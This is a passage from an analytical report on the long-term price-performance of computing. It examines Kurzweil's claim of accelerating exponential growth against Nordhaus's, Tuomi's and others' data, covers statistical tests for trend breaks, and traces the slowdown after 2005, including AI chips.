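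Nordhaus finds that progress sped up sharply around 1944, just when he stops rating machines by addition time, but the change of unit does not seem to be the cause. As a check, he timed a personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Using a formula based on those times, he rated the computer 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand. His chained index gave 410 billion, which is very close for so large a range. The index also grew at nearly the same pace as addition speed alone from 1900 to 1978.

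Over short periods the choice of benchmark can matter more. For 30 personal computers tested between December 1998 and November 1999, performance per dollar grew at a logarithmic rate of 38% a year on one benchmark and 24% on another. These rates correspond to doubling times of 1.8 and 2.9 years. The gap is uncertain because each rate has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Nordhaus asked the benchmarks' publishers about the gap and got no explanation.

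Some units leave out part of what a buyer pays for. Farmer and Lafond point out that a kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in any year, whereas television sets have improved greatly in quality. According to Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time* (2025), the cost of a basic operation can be compared across every kind of computer, but it doesn't count how much data the machine can store or how well it moves data in and out.

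Measurement can also hide a bend. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, examined a study that found the quality-adjusted prices of Intel processors kept falling at an unchanged rate. He concluded that the steady rate was most likely an artefact of variables missing from the study's model.

### Choosing machines after the fact

A chart-maker can bend a line just by choosing which machines to include, without altering any figure. Suppose the price-performance of a typical machine doubles every two years for 40 years, and the best machine on the market is always ten times better than the typical one. If a chart uses typical machines for the first 20 years and then moves gradually to the best ones, the second half gains an extra factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, and the doubling time appears to fall from 2.0 years to 1.5. This bend is an error, because a chart of only typical machines or only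 the best ones would show a straight line.

The early part of a computing chart is especially sensitive to errors because it contains so few machines. Nordhaus collected data on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of early machines' performance differed by as much as a factor of three. If the true doubling time were three years, rating the first machine three times too high would make it appear to be 3.4 years over the first 40 years, and the later bend would look larger. Ilkka Tuomi has disputed particular machines on Kurzweil's chart.

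A fixed selection rule reduces the problem. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues keep only machines that beat every earlier one, so a missing machine affects the results only if it set a record. A rule can also bias the results in a known direction. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. The remaining 53 are suitable for studying how technologies improve, but they overstate how quickly technologies improve in general.

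### Testing for a bend

Statistical tests for a bend compare a straight line through the logarithms of the data,

ln y = a + bt,

with a more flexible one. A quadratic adds a term ct², which makes the growth rate b + 2ct, so a positive c means an upward bend. A broken line has a corner at a date τ:

ln y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ).

Here d is the change in the growth rate at the break.

The flexible line always fits at least as well, because it can take the shape of the straight one. A fair comparison therefore needs a penalty for each extra parameter. Nagy and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

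BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L,

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of data points and L the likelihood, which measures how well the line fits. A lower score is better. With 40 machines, each extra parameter must raise ln L by more than 1.84 to be worth including.

Nagy and colleagues applied these methods to six long records of data storage, transmission and calculation, and rejected the straight line in all six. But the scores for a broken line, a hyperbolic curve and a double exponential were too close to rank, so the test could detect a bend but could not distinguish a single corner from continuous acceleration.

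The usual formulas also assume that each machine's distance from the line is independent of its neighbours'. But computers from the same few years tend to lie above or below the line together, so 40 machines provide less information than 40 independent measurements. Ignoring this makes a chance wiggle look statistically significant. Nagy and colleagues accounted for it with a model in which deviations persist for a while and then fade.

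### Break dates found by searching

Testing for a break is simplest when its date is known beforehand. According to the documentation for EViews, a statistics program, Chow introduced such a test in 1960. In the same year, Quandt proposed trying every possible date and choosing the one with the strongest result.

Searching many dates for a break makes a false alarm more likely. If a researcher tested 20 independent dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Neighbouring break dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. A break found by searching therefore has to pass a stricter threshold.

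Donald Andrews worked out such thresholds in 1993. In a correction, *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, Andrews (2003) reported that his original thresholds for breaks in eight coefficients at once were too low, so a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 8.4% of the time. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) extended the theory to several breaks and to data in which successive errors are related.

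Standard thresholds can still fail for records like Kurzweil's. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's thresholds work poorly when an explanatory variable changes slowly or when the scatter of the data varies over time. According to teaching notes from the University of Washington, a different stability test has a similar problem, because its thresholds change if an explanatory variable follows a trend. On a price-performance chart, the explanatory variable is the date, which is a pure trend.

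A safer method is to simulate thousands of records with a constant growth rate and realistic scatter, find the best break in each, and count how many of those breaks are as strong as the one in the real data. O'Reilly and Whelan recommend a version of this.

These cautions apply to both computing studies. Nordhaus found his 1944 break by searching the data, and notes that he cannot clearly distinguish 1944 from neighbouring years with these data. Nagy and colleagues also estimated their break dates from the data, partly because Steve Jurvetson had warned them that picking segments by eye was "too tempting a source of bias". They treated the break date as one extra parameter, which does not fully correct for the search, so their evidence for a broken line is probably weaker than it looks. But their case against a straight line does not depend on that evidence, because the hyperbolic curve,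 which has no break date to search for, also fitted significantly better than the straight line.

A break in a chart is more credible when there is an independent reason to expect it, and Flamm describes one in chip manufacturing. Until the mid-1990s, a new generation of technology arrived about every three years and halved the area of silicon each transistor needed. The cost of processing a given area hardly changed, so the cost of a transistor fell by about 21% a year. American chipmakers then organised a shared plan to speed up the cycle, and the interval shortened to two years, which implies a fall of almost 30% a year. Sources date the change anywhere from 1995 to 1998, but its cause is known. A bend caused by the shorter cycle would reflect faster progress.

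### Random walks with constant drift

Chance can produce large bends if its effects accumulate. Farmer and Lafond describe the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

The drift μ is the average change per year and stays constant. The shock n_t is random and differs from year to year. Written out from the beginning, the equation becomes

y_t = y₀ + μt + n₁ + n₂ + … + n_t.

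In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a lucky year has a permanent effect, whereas it would have no effect on the next year if the data scattered independently around a fixed trend line. A run of unusually large cost reductions late in the record can therefore look like an upward bend in price-performance, even though μ has not changed.

Such bends can be large. Farmer and Lafond estimated that the cost of DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's main memory, fell at an average logarithmic rate of 0.45 a year, with yearly shocks that had a standard deviation of 0.38. If the shocks are independent, the average rate over a decade has a standard deviation of 0.38/√10, or 0.12, and the difference between two successive decades has a standard deviation of 0.17. A change of that size would shorten the doubling time from 1.9 years in one decade to 1.3 in the next.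 About one pair of decades in three would show a change at least that large, upward or downward, by chance alone. For transistors, which had smaller shocks, the equivalent change is from 1.6 years to 1.3.

The true figures are probably larger, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond matched their data best by assuming that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the following year's change. For DRAM, this assumption makes the typical change larger, a fall from 2.1 years to 1.2. They warn that their records are too short to estimate the carry-over well, and a simple average across technologies gives only about 25%.

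To test the model, Farmer and Lafond forecast each technology's cost from past dates, using only the data available at the time. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the model predicts. Forecasts based on longer histories were also more accurate, as expected if the drift stays constant. This does not prove that the drift never changes. Many of the records cover only 15 or 20 years, and Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear breaks, which their model treats as noise.

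Over longer periods, the shocks average out. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks. Their fitted relationship gives a standard deviation of about 0.27 for a technology improving at 0.33 a year, the average rate in Kurzweil's formula for the twentieth century. With a 63% carry-over, chance alone would typically make the growth rates in the two halves of a century differ by about 0.07. In Kurzweil's formula they are about 0.23 and 0.43, a difference of 0.20. Random shocks would rarely produce a bend that large if early calculators fluctuated no more than the products in Farmer and Lafond's data and the machines on the chart are well chosen and correctly rated.

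### A checklist for bent charts

- **Parts:** If the line shows a total or the best of several technologies, plot each one separately and see whether any of them bends.
- **Baseline:** Look for a constant amount in the quantity or its price, and redraw the line without it.
- **Prices:** Find out whether the chart corrects for inflation, and try a second index such as wages.
- **Units:** Note every date at which the measure of performance changes. Be suspicious of a bend that starts at one of them.
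- **Selection:** Look for a rule that decides which machines appear, then remove the first and last few points to see whether the bend survives.
- **Break date:** Ask whether anyone had a reason to expect a break at that date before seeing the data. If not, apply the stricter test for a searched date.
- **Chance:** Simulate a random walk with constant drift and the same year-to-year variation, and count how often it bends as much as the real line.

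## Whether the record from 1900 to 2005 bends

Moravec's 1998 figure is the simplest evidence for a bend. In the caption, Moravec reported a thousandfold gain in the speed of mechanical and electromechanical calculators from 1900 to 1940, then a millionfold increase from 1940 to 1980. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, and a millionfold gain is about twenty. Each took 40 years, so the doubling time fell from about four years to about two, and the line on the chart became twice as steep.

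The caption compares the calculators of 1940 with "manual methods", meaning a person working on paper, rather than with the calculators of 1900. Nordhaus rates the typical machine of the late nineteenth century at 6.5 times a person's speed. Compared with such a machine, Moravec's thousandfold gain shrinks to about 150-fold, or a doubling every 5.5 years, which would make the later bend larger.

Two averages also cannot show where the line bent. The doubling time could have dropped abruptly from four years to two in 1940. Or the growth rate could have risen smoothly, doubling every 40 years, so that the doubling time was 5.8 years in 1900, 2.9 in 1940 and 1.4 in 1980. Both histories give ten doublings from 1900 to 1940 and twenty from 1940 to 1980. From 1980 to 2020, however, the first would give twenty more doublings and the second forty, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about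 a million. Moravec added that the pace had quickened again since 1980, which is evidence against a single abrupt change but fits either a smooth rise or a second abrupt change.

### Tuomi's challenge

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi questioned whether the growth had been exponential at all. He examined the popular versions of Moore's law, including the claim that computing power at a fixed price doubles every 18 months, and concluded that none matched the evidence.

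Tuomi began with transistor counts. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors. If the number had doubled every 18 months, a chip in 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than Intel's Pentium 4, which had about 42 million. Assuming a doubling every two years gives a figure that is off by only about 10 million. But growth was uneven. By Tuomi's estimates, the count doubled every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The count then rose quickly as Intel moved cache memory onto the processor chip.

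Those counts concern Moore's law more than Kurzweil's chart, which plots speed per dollar. Tuomi came closer to Kurzweil's measure when he fitted a trend to the instruction rates of Intel's processors from 1971 to 1995. The rates rose about tenfold per decade, doubling in a little over three years. But this fit leaves out price and includes every version of each processor. Intel sold the 80386 in at least ten versions, some designed for low cost or low power consumption. A trend through all versions of the processors can be much flatter than one through the machines that gave the most computing per dollar.

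In 2003 Tuomi turned to Kurzweil's own argument in a second paper, *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change*, and Nanotechnology Now published an announcement of a live debate between the two men. They disagreed partly about individual machines, including what date to assign Charles Babbage's calculating engine and the price of the IBM 7090, a transistor computer from about 1960.

Of these two entries, Babbage's engine matters more. The 7090 is near the middle of the chart, and an error of a factor of two in its price would move one point by one doubling, on a chart that covers about 48 doublings in the twentieth century. Babbage's engine would be at the far left, where few other points constrain the line. Nordhaus notes that nobody built either of Babbage's two machines during his lifetime, so any speed or price for them is an estimate. The engine's date matters too. If a thousandfold gain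 separates it from the machines of 1940, the doubling time is four years if the chart puts the engine at 1900 but seven if it puts it at 1870, so an earlier date would strengthen the case for a bend.

The whole line depends on whether the chart uses a machine's rated speed or the speed it achieves in use. Tuomi points out that the Intel 8088 needed about 12 clock cycles for one instruction, whereas processors of his day could complete three or more instructions per cycle. A chart of clock speeds would miss this gain, a factor of at least 36. Rated speeds can also overstate a machine's performance, because the links from a processor to its memory and other devices are often ten times slower than the links inside the chip. Software uses up some of the gain too. Gordon Moore remarked that many tasks took longer on his newer 196-megahertz computer running Windows 95 than on his old 60-megahertz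 one running Windows 3.1.

If machines always achieved the same fraction of their rated speed, plotting achieved speed instead would move the line down without changing its shape. If the fraction fell over time, the line would also be flatter. For example, twenty doublings of rated speed in 30 years give a doubling time of 1.5 years. If the achieved fraction fell tenfold over those 30 years, the doubling time for achieved speed would be 1.8 years.

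### Two meanings of "exponential"

Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, quote part of Kurzweil's reply to Tuomi. If Tuomi were right, Kurzweil wrote, two of his own computers "never really existed". One was a quarter-MIPS machine costing several million dollars that he used at MIT in 1967. The other was a 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for $2,000. He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that the world of information technology was flat, meaning linear.

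If the MIT computer cost $3 million, price-performance improved six-millionfold between the two machines in about 36 years, doubling every 19 months. Adjusting for consumer prices, which rose more than fivefold, shortens the doubling time to about 17 months. Two machines are enough to calculate the average growth rate, but not to tell whether the rate stayed constant.

Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that Tuomi never claimed the trends were linear. They think he used "exponential" strictly, to mean growth at a constant proportional rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely, and they find this difference even clearer in Tuomi's reply to Kurzweil. A quantity that keeps growing by large multiples over a long period, but at an uneven rate, is exponential only in the loose sense.

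Under the strict definition, Kurzweil's double exponential is not exponential either, because its growth rate keeps rising. He and Tuomi could therefore have agreed that no single doubling time describes the record. But Kurzweil made agreement harder by also using language that suggests strict exponential growth. In a later book, *How to Create a Mind*, he wrote that the price-performance of information technologies follows "amazingly precise exponential trajectories".

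### Converting price falls into doubling times

Much of Tuomi's evidence comes from studies of quality-adjusted prices, which estimate how much a computer's price would have changed if its features had stayed the same. It is easy to make mistakes when converting these price declines into doubling times.

Suppose that the price of a fixed amount of computing falls by 32% in a year. The same computing then costs 68% of its old price, and a fixed sum buys 1/0.68, or 1.47 times as much. Price-performance has grown by 47%, not 32%. For a yearly price fall of r, the doubling time in years is

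T = ln 2 / −ln(1 − r),

which gives 1.8 years, or about 22 months, for a fall of 32%. Treating the fall as a 32% gain in performance would give ln 2 / ln 1.32, or 30 months.

Tuomi's halving times are too long. He converts yearly price falls of 20% and 30% into halving times of 45 and 32 months, but those are the doubling times for yearly gains of 20% and 30%. The correct halving times are about 37 and 23 months. The table applies the same correction to the other estimates he reports.

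| Estimate | Yearly price fall | Halving time in Tuomi's paper | Corrected halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktop computers, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktop computers, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Personal computers, 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

The first three rows come from a study by the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues, and the last from one by Ariel Pakes. After the correction, Berndt's figures for the late 1990s show prices halving faster than every 18 months, contrary to Tuomi's conclusion. His conclusion still holds for earlier periods, since none of the older studies he cites shows prices halving that fast.

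In *The Pessimist*, Arnold Kling drew on Tuomi's paper for a doubling time closer to three years than to 18 months, and noted how much this would affect Kurzweil's long-term predictions. After the correction, three years is near the slow end of the range Tuomi gives for the studies available around 1990.

Berndt's three figures show the halving time for desktop computers falling from 42 months to 16 in about two decades, a large upward bend in price-performance. Studies of earlier machines show a slowdown. One found that mainframe prices fell 27% a year from 1953 to 1972 (a halving time of 26 months), and another found that they fell only 13.8% a year from 1972 to 1984 (56 months). Price declines for memory chips slowed later, from 41% a year in the late 1970s to 19% in the early 1990s.

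These comparisons are rough because the studies cover different products and use different methods. For personal computers in the late 1990s, Berndt's and Pakes's estimates differ by more than Berndt's own estimates changed over twenty years. Tuomi has good reason to say that economists had not settled how to measure the price of computing.

### Nordhaus's break in the 1940s

Nordhaus avoids part of this problem by measuring how much work a machine does rather than its features. His unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. A machine rated 100 does the same mix of work 100 times as fast. He calculates cost by adding a machine's yearly operating expenses to the cost of owning it, which he estimates by assuming a 10% real interest rate, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year.

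His dataset depends partly on Moravec's, because he uses Moravec's formula as one of his measures of performance and some of Moravec's estimates for manual calculation. For the years after 1945, his main sources are surveys by the US Army Research Laboratory, Kenneth Knight's ratings from the 1960s, and a list compiled by John McCallum.

The cost of a computation in constant prices fell by a factor of about seven trillion between manual calculation in 1850 and the machines of 2006. Almost none of that decline came before the Second World War. A million seconds (about 278 hours) of calculation by a clerk cost $458 in 2006 prices. The median machine of 1900–1939 did the same work for $92, and the median machine of the 1960s did it for about three cents.

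Nordhaus estimated the trend with a line that could change slope in 1945 and every ten years after that. The next table shows his rates as doubling times, next to those from Kurzweil's formula at the middle of each ten-year period.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic rate) | Doubling time, Nordhaus | Doubling time, Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years | 4.1 years in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 |
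| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| After 1995 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The line has two large upward breaks. The change of slope in 1945 is 6.8 times its standard error, and the one in 1985 is 6.3 times. The pre-war rate of 0.6% has a standard error of 1.0 percentage points, so it is consistent with no progress. Between the two breaks progress slowed, and the doubling time rose from 1.5 years to 3.2. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown, but other researchers using a different method also found weak figures for mainframes between 1972 and 1984, which suggests that it was real.

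Kurzweil's formula predicts neither such a slowdown nor a sudden change in 1985. In the formula, the doubling time shortens every year, and it should have been about a year and a half when Nordhaus found more than three years. Nordhaus's post-war record looks more like a series of fast and slow periods than a steady acceleration.

His rates are much faster than those in official price indexes. For 1969 to 2004, the US government's index for computers and peripherals fell by 18.7% a year after inflation, while the cost of computing in Nordhaus's data fell by 50.7% a year over almost the same period. The doubling times are 3.7 and 1.4 years. Nordhaus attributes part of the gap to the indexes valuing a computer by the prices of its components rather than by its performance. Such indexes measure something different from Kurzweil's chart, so Tuomi's price studies are limited evidence against it.

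### The machines before 1945

Kurzweil and Nordhaus largely agree about the total gain from 1945 to 2005. Kurzweil's formula gives about 37 doublings, and Nordhaus's rates give about 40. But for 1900 to 1945, the formula gives nearly 15 doublings, while Nordhaus's pre-war rate gives less than half of one. The case for a smooth bend therefore depends heavily on the few machines at the left of the chart.

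Nordhaus warns that his figures for this period are subject to large errors. But even the threefold disagreement between some estimates of early machines is only 1.6 doublings, far too few to close the gap. The two men must be measuring different things or different machines.

Some of the difference comes from what they count as cost. Kurzweil divides a machine's speed by its purchase price, while Nordhaus includes the expense of running it. In his data, the million-unit job on the median machine of 1900–1939 cost as much as 31 hours of labour. At the median speed, the job took about 16 hours, so each hour of machine time cost about two hours' wages. By his formula, owning the machine could account for that figure only if its price was about ten years' wages. Operating costs, including pay for the person pressing the keys, probably made up most of the hourly cost, so a cheaper adding machine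 would have reduced it only slightly.

But speed alone also grew slowly in Nordhaus's data. The best machines before the war were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, well short of the thousandfold gain in Moravec's caption. The end date may explain some of this gap. Nordhaus dates the first relay machines in his study to 1939, so a period that ends in 1940 can include the beginning of a faster technology.

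There is also reason to doubt the start of Kurzweil's curve. In 1909 Burroughs, which made adding machines, reported that a clerk could add a column of figures six times as fast with one of its machines as without one. That is about one addition per second in Nordhaus's terms. The fitted curve for 1909 gives about one calculation every five and a half hours per $1,000, so a machine doing one addition per second would have to cost about $20 million, adjusted for inflation, to lie on the curve. Multiplication was slower, but even at one calculation every ten seconds the price would have to be about $2 million. Manufacturers made about 120,000 calculating machines between 1901 and 1910, which would have been impossible at such prices.

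Ordinary adding machines must therefore have been far above Kurzweil's fitted curve. If one cost $20,000 in the same dollars, it would be a thousand times, or ten doublings, above it. Raising the left end of the curve by that much would remove most of the growth that the formula assigns to the years before 1945. The curve would still bend, but it would be nearly flat at first and turn much more sharply in the 1940s.

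### Records that follow a function

*A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2006) organises the history of information technology by what the devices do. A record organised this way can follow one task, such as processing information, through every technology that people have used for it. This suits Kurzweil's argument, which is about progress across successive technologies.

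Muehlhauser and Rieber used Koh and Magee's data to check Kurzweil's claim about computations per dollar, partly because they could not find the sources of his later chart or tell whether he had adjusted it for inflation. They added data on newer machines from hardware review sites, corrected the prices for inflation and plotted MIPS per dollar. They describe the result as a continuing exponential trend. That supports Kurzweil's claim that computations per dollar kept multiplying over a long period. But a rising line on a logarithmic chart can look straight and still bend, and they report no test of whether the growth rate changed.

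They found less regular trends in other parts of the computer. The cost of SRAM, a fast type of memory, dropped steeply from 1980 to 1990 and more slowly afterwards. The capacity of a new DRAM chip quadrupled every three years for about 20 years, then doubled every two years from 1998. The doubling time lengthened from 18 months to 24, so the curve bent downward during the same years in which Nordhaus found processors improving unusually fast.

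The test by Nagy and colleagues is still the best statistical evidence that progress in information technology as a whole sped up over the long term, although it does not establish the shape of the acceleration. Their six records include storage and transmission, so the result does not depend only on early calculators.

### A break or a smooth bend

For computing, a break in the 1940s has a physical explanation. Mechanical calculators rely on moving parts, while vacuum tubes switch a current without them. In Nordhaus's data, the median machine of 1900–1939 completed 0.75 cycles per second, and the median machine of the 1940s completed 25,000. Anyone who knew how the two kinds of machine worked would have expected the pace to change around then, even without seeing the chart.

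Price-performance improved less suddenly than speed because the first electronic computers were expensive. The median machine of the 1940s was more than 90 times as fast as its predecessors, but a computation on it cost only about 70% less. The cost began to fall steeply as electronic computers improved during the 1950s.

The evidence for further acceleration after the break is weaker. Nordhaus's rates give about 18 doublings from 1945 to 1975 and about 23 from 1975 to 2005, so the average doubling time fell from 1.7 years to 1.3. The annual logarithmic growth rate rose by 0.11. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, with the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a whole century, would typically produce a difference of about 0.10 between two 30-year periods by chance. The post-war change is about that size, while the change around 1945 is more than four times as large.

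The acceleration of 1985 is harder to dismiss, because Jim Gray's *What Next?* also dates the start of yearly doubling to that year. Gray's other change in slope, in 1955, is later than the break Nordhaus found. Gray reached the same broad conclusion as Kurzweil, that progress "seems to be accelerating", but from a line made of straight segments.

Part of the late acceleration may reflect a change in which machines were on sale. Moravec noticed that the points on his chart were less scattered in the 1990s, and he suggested that stronger competition was driving poor machines off the market sooner. If so, the typical machine would have improved faster than the best one. Suppose the best machines doubled in price-performance every 1.5 years, while over a decade typical machines rose from a tenth of the best machines' price-performance to half of it. Typical machines would then have doubled every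 1.1 years. Buyers benefit from this faster improvement, but it cannot continue once typical machines have caught up with the best.

The record up to 2005 supports a large break around the arrival of electronic computing better than a smooth bend across the whole century. A single break does not perfectly describe the later decades, because growth slowed in the 1970s and recovered after 1985. But these swings give little support to Kurzweil's more specific claim in his 2001 essay that the rate of exponential growth is "itself growing exponentially".

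The choice makes a large difference to forecasts. The next table extends three readings of the record from 2005 to 2045.

| Reading of the record | Doubling time after 2005 | Doublings by 2045 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One break in the 1940s, with the average post-war rate continuing | 1.5 years | 27 | about 130 million times |
| A second break in 1985, with the rate since 1995 continuing | 1.1 years | 35 | about 37 billion times |
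| Kurzweil's smooth bend | 1.1 years, falling to 0.7 | 45 or 46 | about 50 trillion times |

The second and third readings have almost the same slope in 2005 and differ in whether that slope keeps rising. Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain in 2023 and of all human brains in 2049. If his estimates of the brain and of computing in 2000 are right, but price-performance improves only at its average post-war rate, those dates move to about 2034 and 2083.

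## What has happened to price-performance since 2005

Kurzweil published his formula in 2001, so it can be tested against machines sold since then, which he could not have used to fit it. The formula predicts that between 2005 and 2023 the doubling time falls from 1.1 years to 0.9 and price-performance rises about 220,000-fold. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought only about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation. That is 13.5 doublings instead of nearly 18, or about one-twentieth of the predicted improvement. The shortfall is much larger in records of ordinary processors and memory chips.

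### The end of rising clock speeds

Kurzweil's explanation of yearly doubling depended on circuits getting faster as well as smaller. The gain in speed stopped around 2004.

Until then, engineers had relied on a rule called Dennard scaling, under which a transistor 30% shorter could switch about 40% faster and use half the power. As transistors became very small, their power use stopped falling in step with their size. Flamm explains that faster chips then produced more heat than affordable cooling could remove. Intel's fastest processors stayed at or below 4 gigahertz for more than a decade. Kurzweil did not anticipate this in his 2005 book. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that its chart of clock speeds extended the trend to 2016 using a 2002 industry forecast, and that actual speeds fell far short.

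Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores help only if software can divide its work among them. According to Amdahl's law, if a share p of a task can run on n cores at once, the task speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

For a task that is 90% divisible, 16 cores give a speedup of 6.4, and no number of cores can give more than 10.

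Flamm measured the slowdown with the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of test programs, run on Intel's desktop processors. The doubling times in the table follow from his growth rates.

| Period | General programs, growth per year | Doubling time | Mathematical programs, growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 1.5 years | 64% | 1.4 years |
| 2000–2004 | 33% | 2.4 years | 34% | 2.4 years |
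| 2005–2012 | 17% | 4.4 years | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 2013–2016 | 17% | 4.4 years | 24% | 3.2 years |

These scores measure how fast a processor completes a single task, so they could miss much of the benefit of extra cores. But Flamm also reports tests that run several copies of a program at once, and those scores also grew by only about 25% a year after 2005.

### Chip prices and manufacturing costs

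Flamm finds that prices also fell more slowly, so they did not make up for slower gains in speed. The US government's price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s, 10.8% a year from 2007 to 2011, and 3.0% a year from 2011 to 2015. At those rates, prices would halve in about one year, six years, and 23 years, respectively.

The index may exaggerate the slowdown. The government did not publish its method, and Flamm suspects it changed more than once. He therefore built his own index from Intel's price lists. Prices in that index also fell more slowly over time, with the yearly decline shrinking from more than 60% in the late 1990s to less than 10% after 2009. Both indexes probably track the price of each model while it is on sale, so they can miss the gain when a new model performs better at the same price.

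Memory followed a similar path. The export price of South Korean DRAM fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by about 2% a year until late 2016. For flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, the yearly fall shrank from 27% to 13%. DRAM chips also gained capacity more slowly. Muehlhauser and Rieber cite a computer architecture textbook that found their capacity doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

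Manufacturing costs explain part of the change. According to Intel's figures, the silicon area per transistor shrank by 96% between 2002 and 2014, while the cost of processing a given area rose 2.5-fold. The cost of a transistor therefore fell by 89%, halving about every 3.8 years. Flamm doubts that these are exact measurements, because the reported shrinkage is identical for five generations in a row. After 2014, new generations of manufacturing technology also stopped arriving every two years, and Intel expected the next one to take about five.

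Companies that design chips but pay others to make them had complained earlier, around 2012, that the newest manufacturing technology raised their cost per transistor. Nvidia and AMD skipped that generation. They launched graphics processors on one technology in 2011 and did not move to a newer one until 2016.

### Ordinary computers

Rik Blok's *Trends in Computing* (2011), which he updated until January 2021, tracks the prices of computer parts in local Canadian shops. In his last figures, memory per dollar was doubling every 53 months, plus or minus 19. Hard-drive capacity per dollar was falling at a rate that would halve it every 85 months. The speed per dollar of a motherboard and processor was doubling every 1,564 months (130 years), with an uncertainty of 5,180 months.

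That last figure means the line was flat. As growth approaches zero, the doubling time approaches infinity, so the growth rate of about 0.5% a year is easier to interpret. Blok weights his fits heavily towards the latest 18 months, so they describe conditions around 2020 rather than the whole period since 2005. He does not adjust for inflation. In 2025, he wrote that the trends had already shown "a dramatic slowdown" by 2021.

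AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) dates the slowdown earlier. Computing power per dollar had risen tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century, a doubling time of 1.2 years. Over the latest six to eight years, a tenfold rise took 10 to 16 years, a doubling time of 3 to 5 years. In a later analysis, AI Impacts tracked machines that were better value than 95% of the others on the market and found a doubling time of 3.7 years, which held steady until early 2017.

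Muehlhauser and Rieber saw a continuing exponential in much the same years, but a slowdown of this size is hard to see on a long chart. After seven years of doubling every 3.7 years instead of every 1.2, price-performance is only a factor of about 15 below the old trend.

### Graphics processors and AI chips

Graphics processors, or GPUs, avoid some of the limits on desktop processors because they perform many simple calculations at once. This suits neural networks, so GPUs and similar chips became the main hardware for AI. The measured growth in their price-performance depends on which type of calculation is counted. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit calculations, so it leaves out the gains from using shorter numbers.

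Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the length of each number in bits, so using shorter numbers cannot by itself make the line rise. For example, a chip that can perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second gets the same score either way.

Epoch AI averaged the price-performance of 24 kinds of AI chips, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. In constant dollars, the average dollar bought 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the quarterly figures gives growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3). Using only the first and last quarters gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. The result depends on the method partly because the record covers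 only about three years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) repeats the estimate of 1.7 years.

The line bends sharply upward in mid-2024. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year before then and about doubled each year afterwards. The average rose because buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. A given chip hardly improves in Epoch AI's data, because Epoch AI assigns most chips a single price throughout. Someone who looked only at the period after the switch might conclude that Kurzweil's curve had returned.

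A longer comparison shows no such acceleration. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over roughly nine years, that is a doubling every 1.7 years, the same as the trend since 2023.

The steady rate is also evidence against Kurzweil's growth equations, in which rising spending shortens the doubling time. Quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose from about $4 billion to $60 billion between early 2023 and the end of 2025, yet the average rate of improvement stayed close to the average since 2016. This evidence is not conclusive, because added spending can take years to produce better chips, and AI chips are only one part of the computer industry.

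### A forecast of a thousandfold gain by 2030

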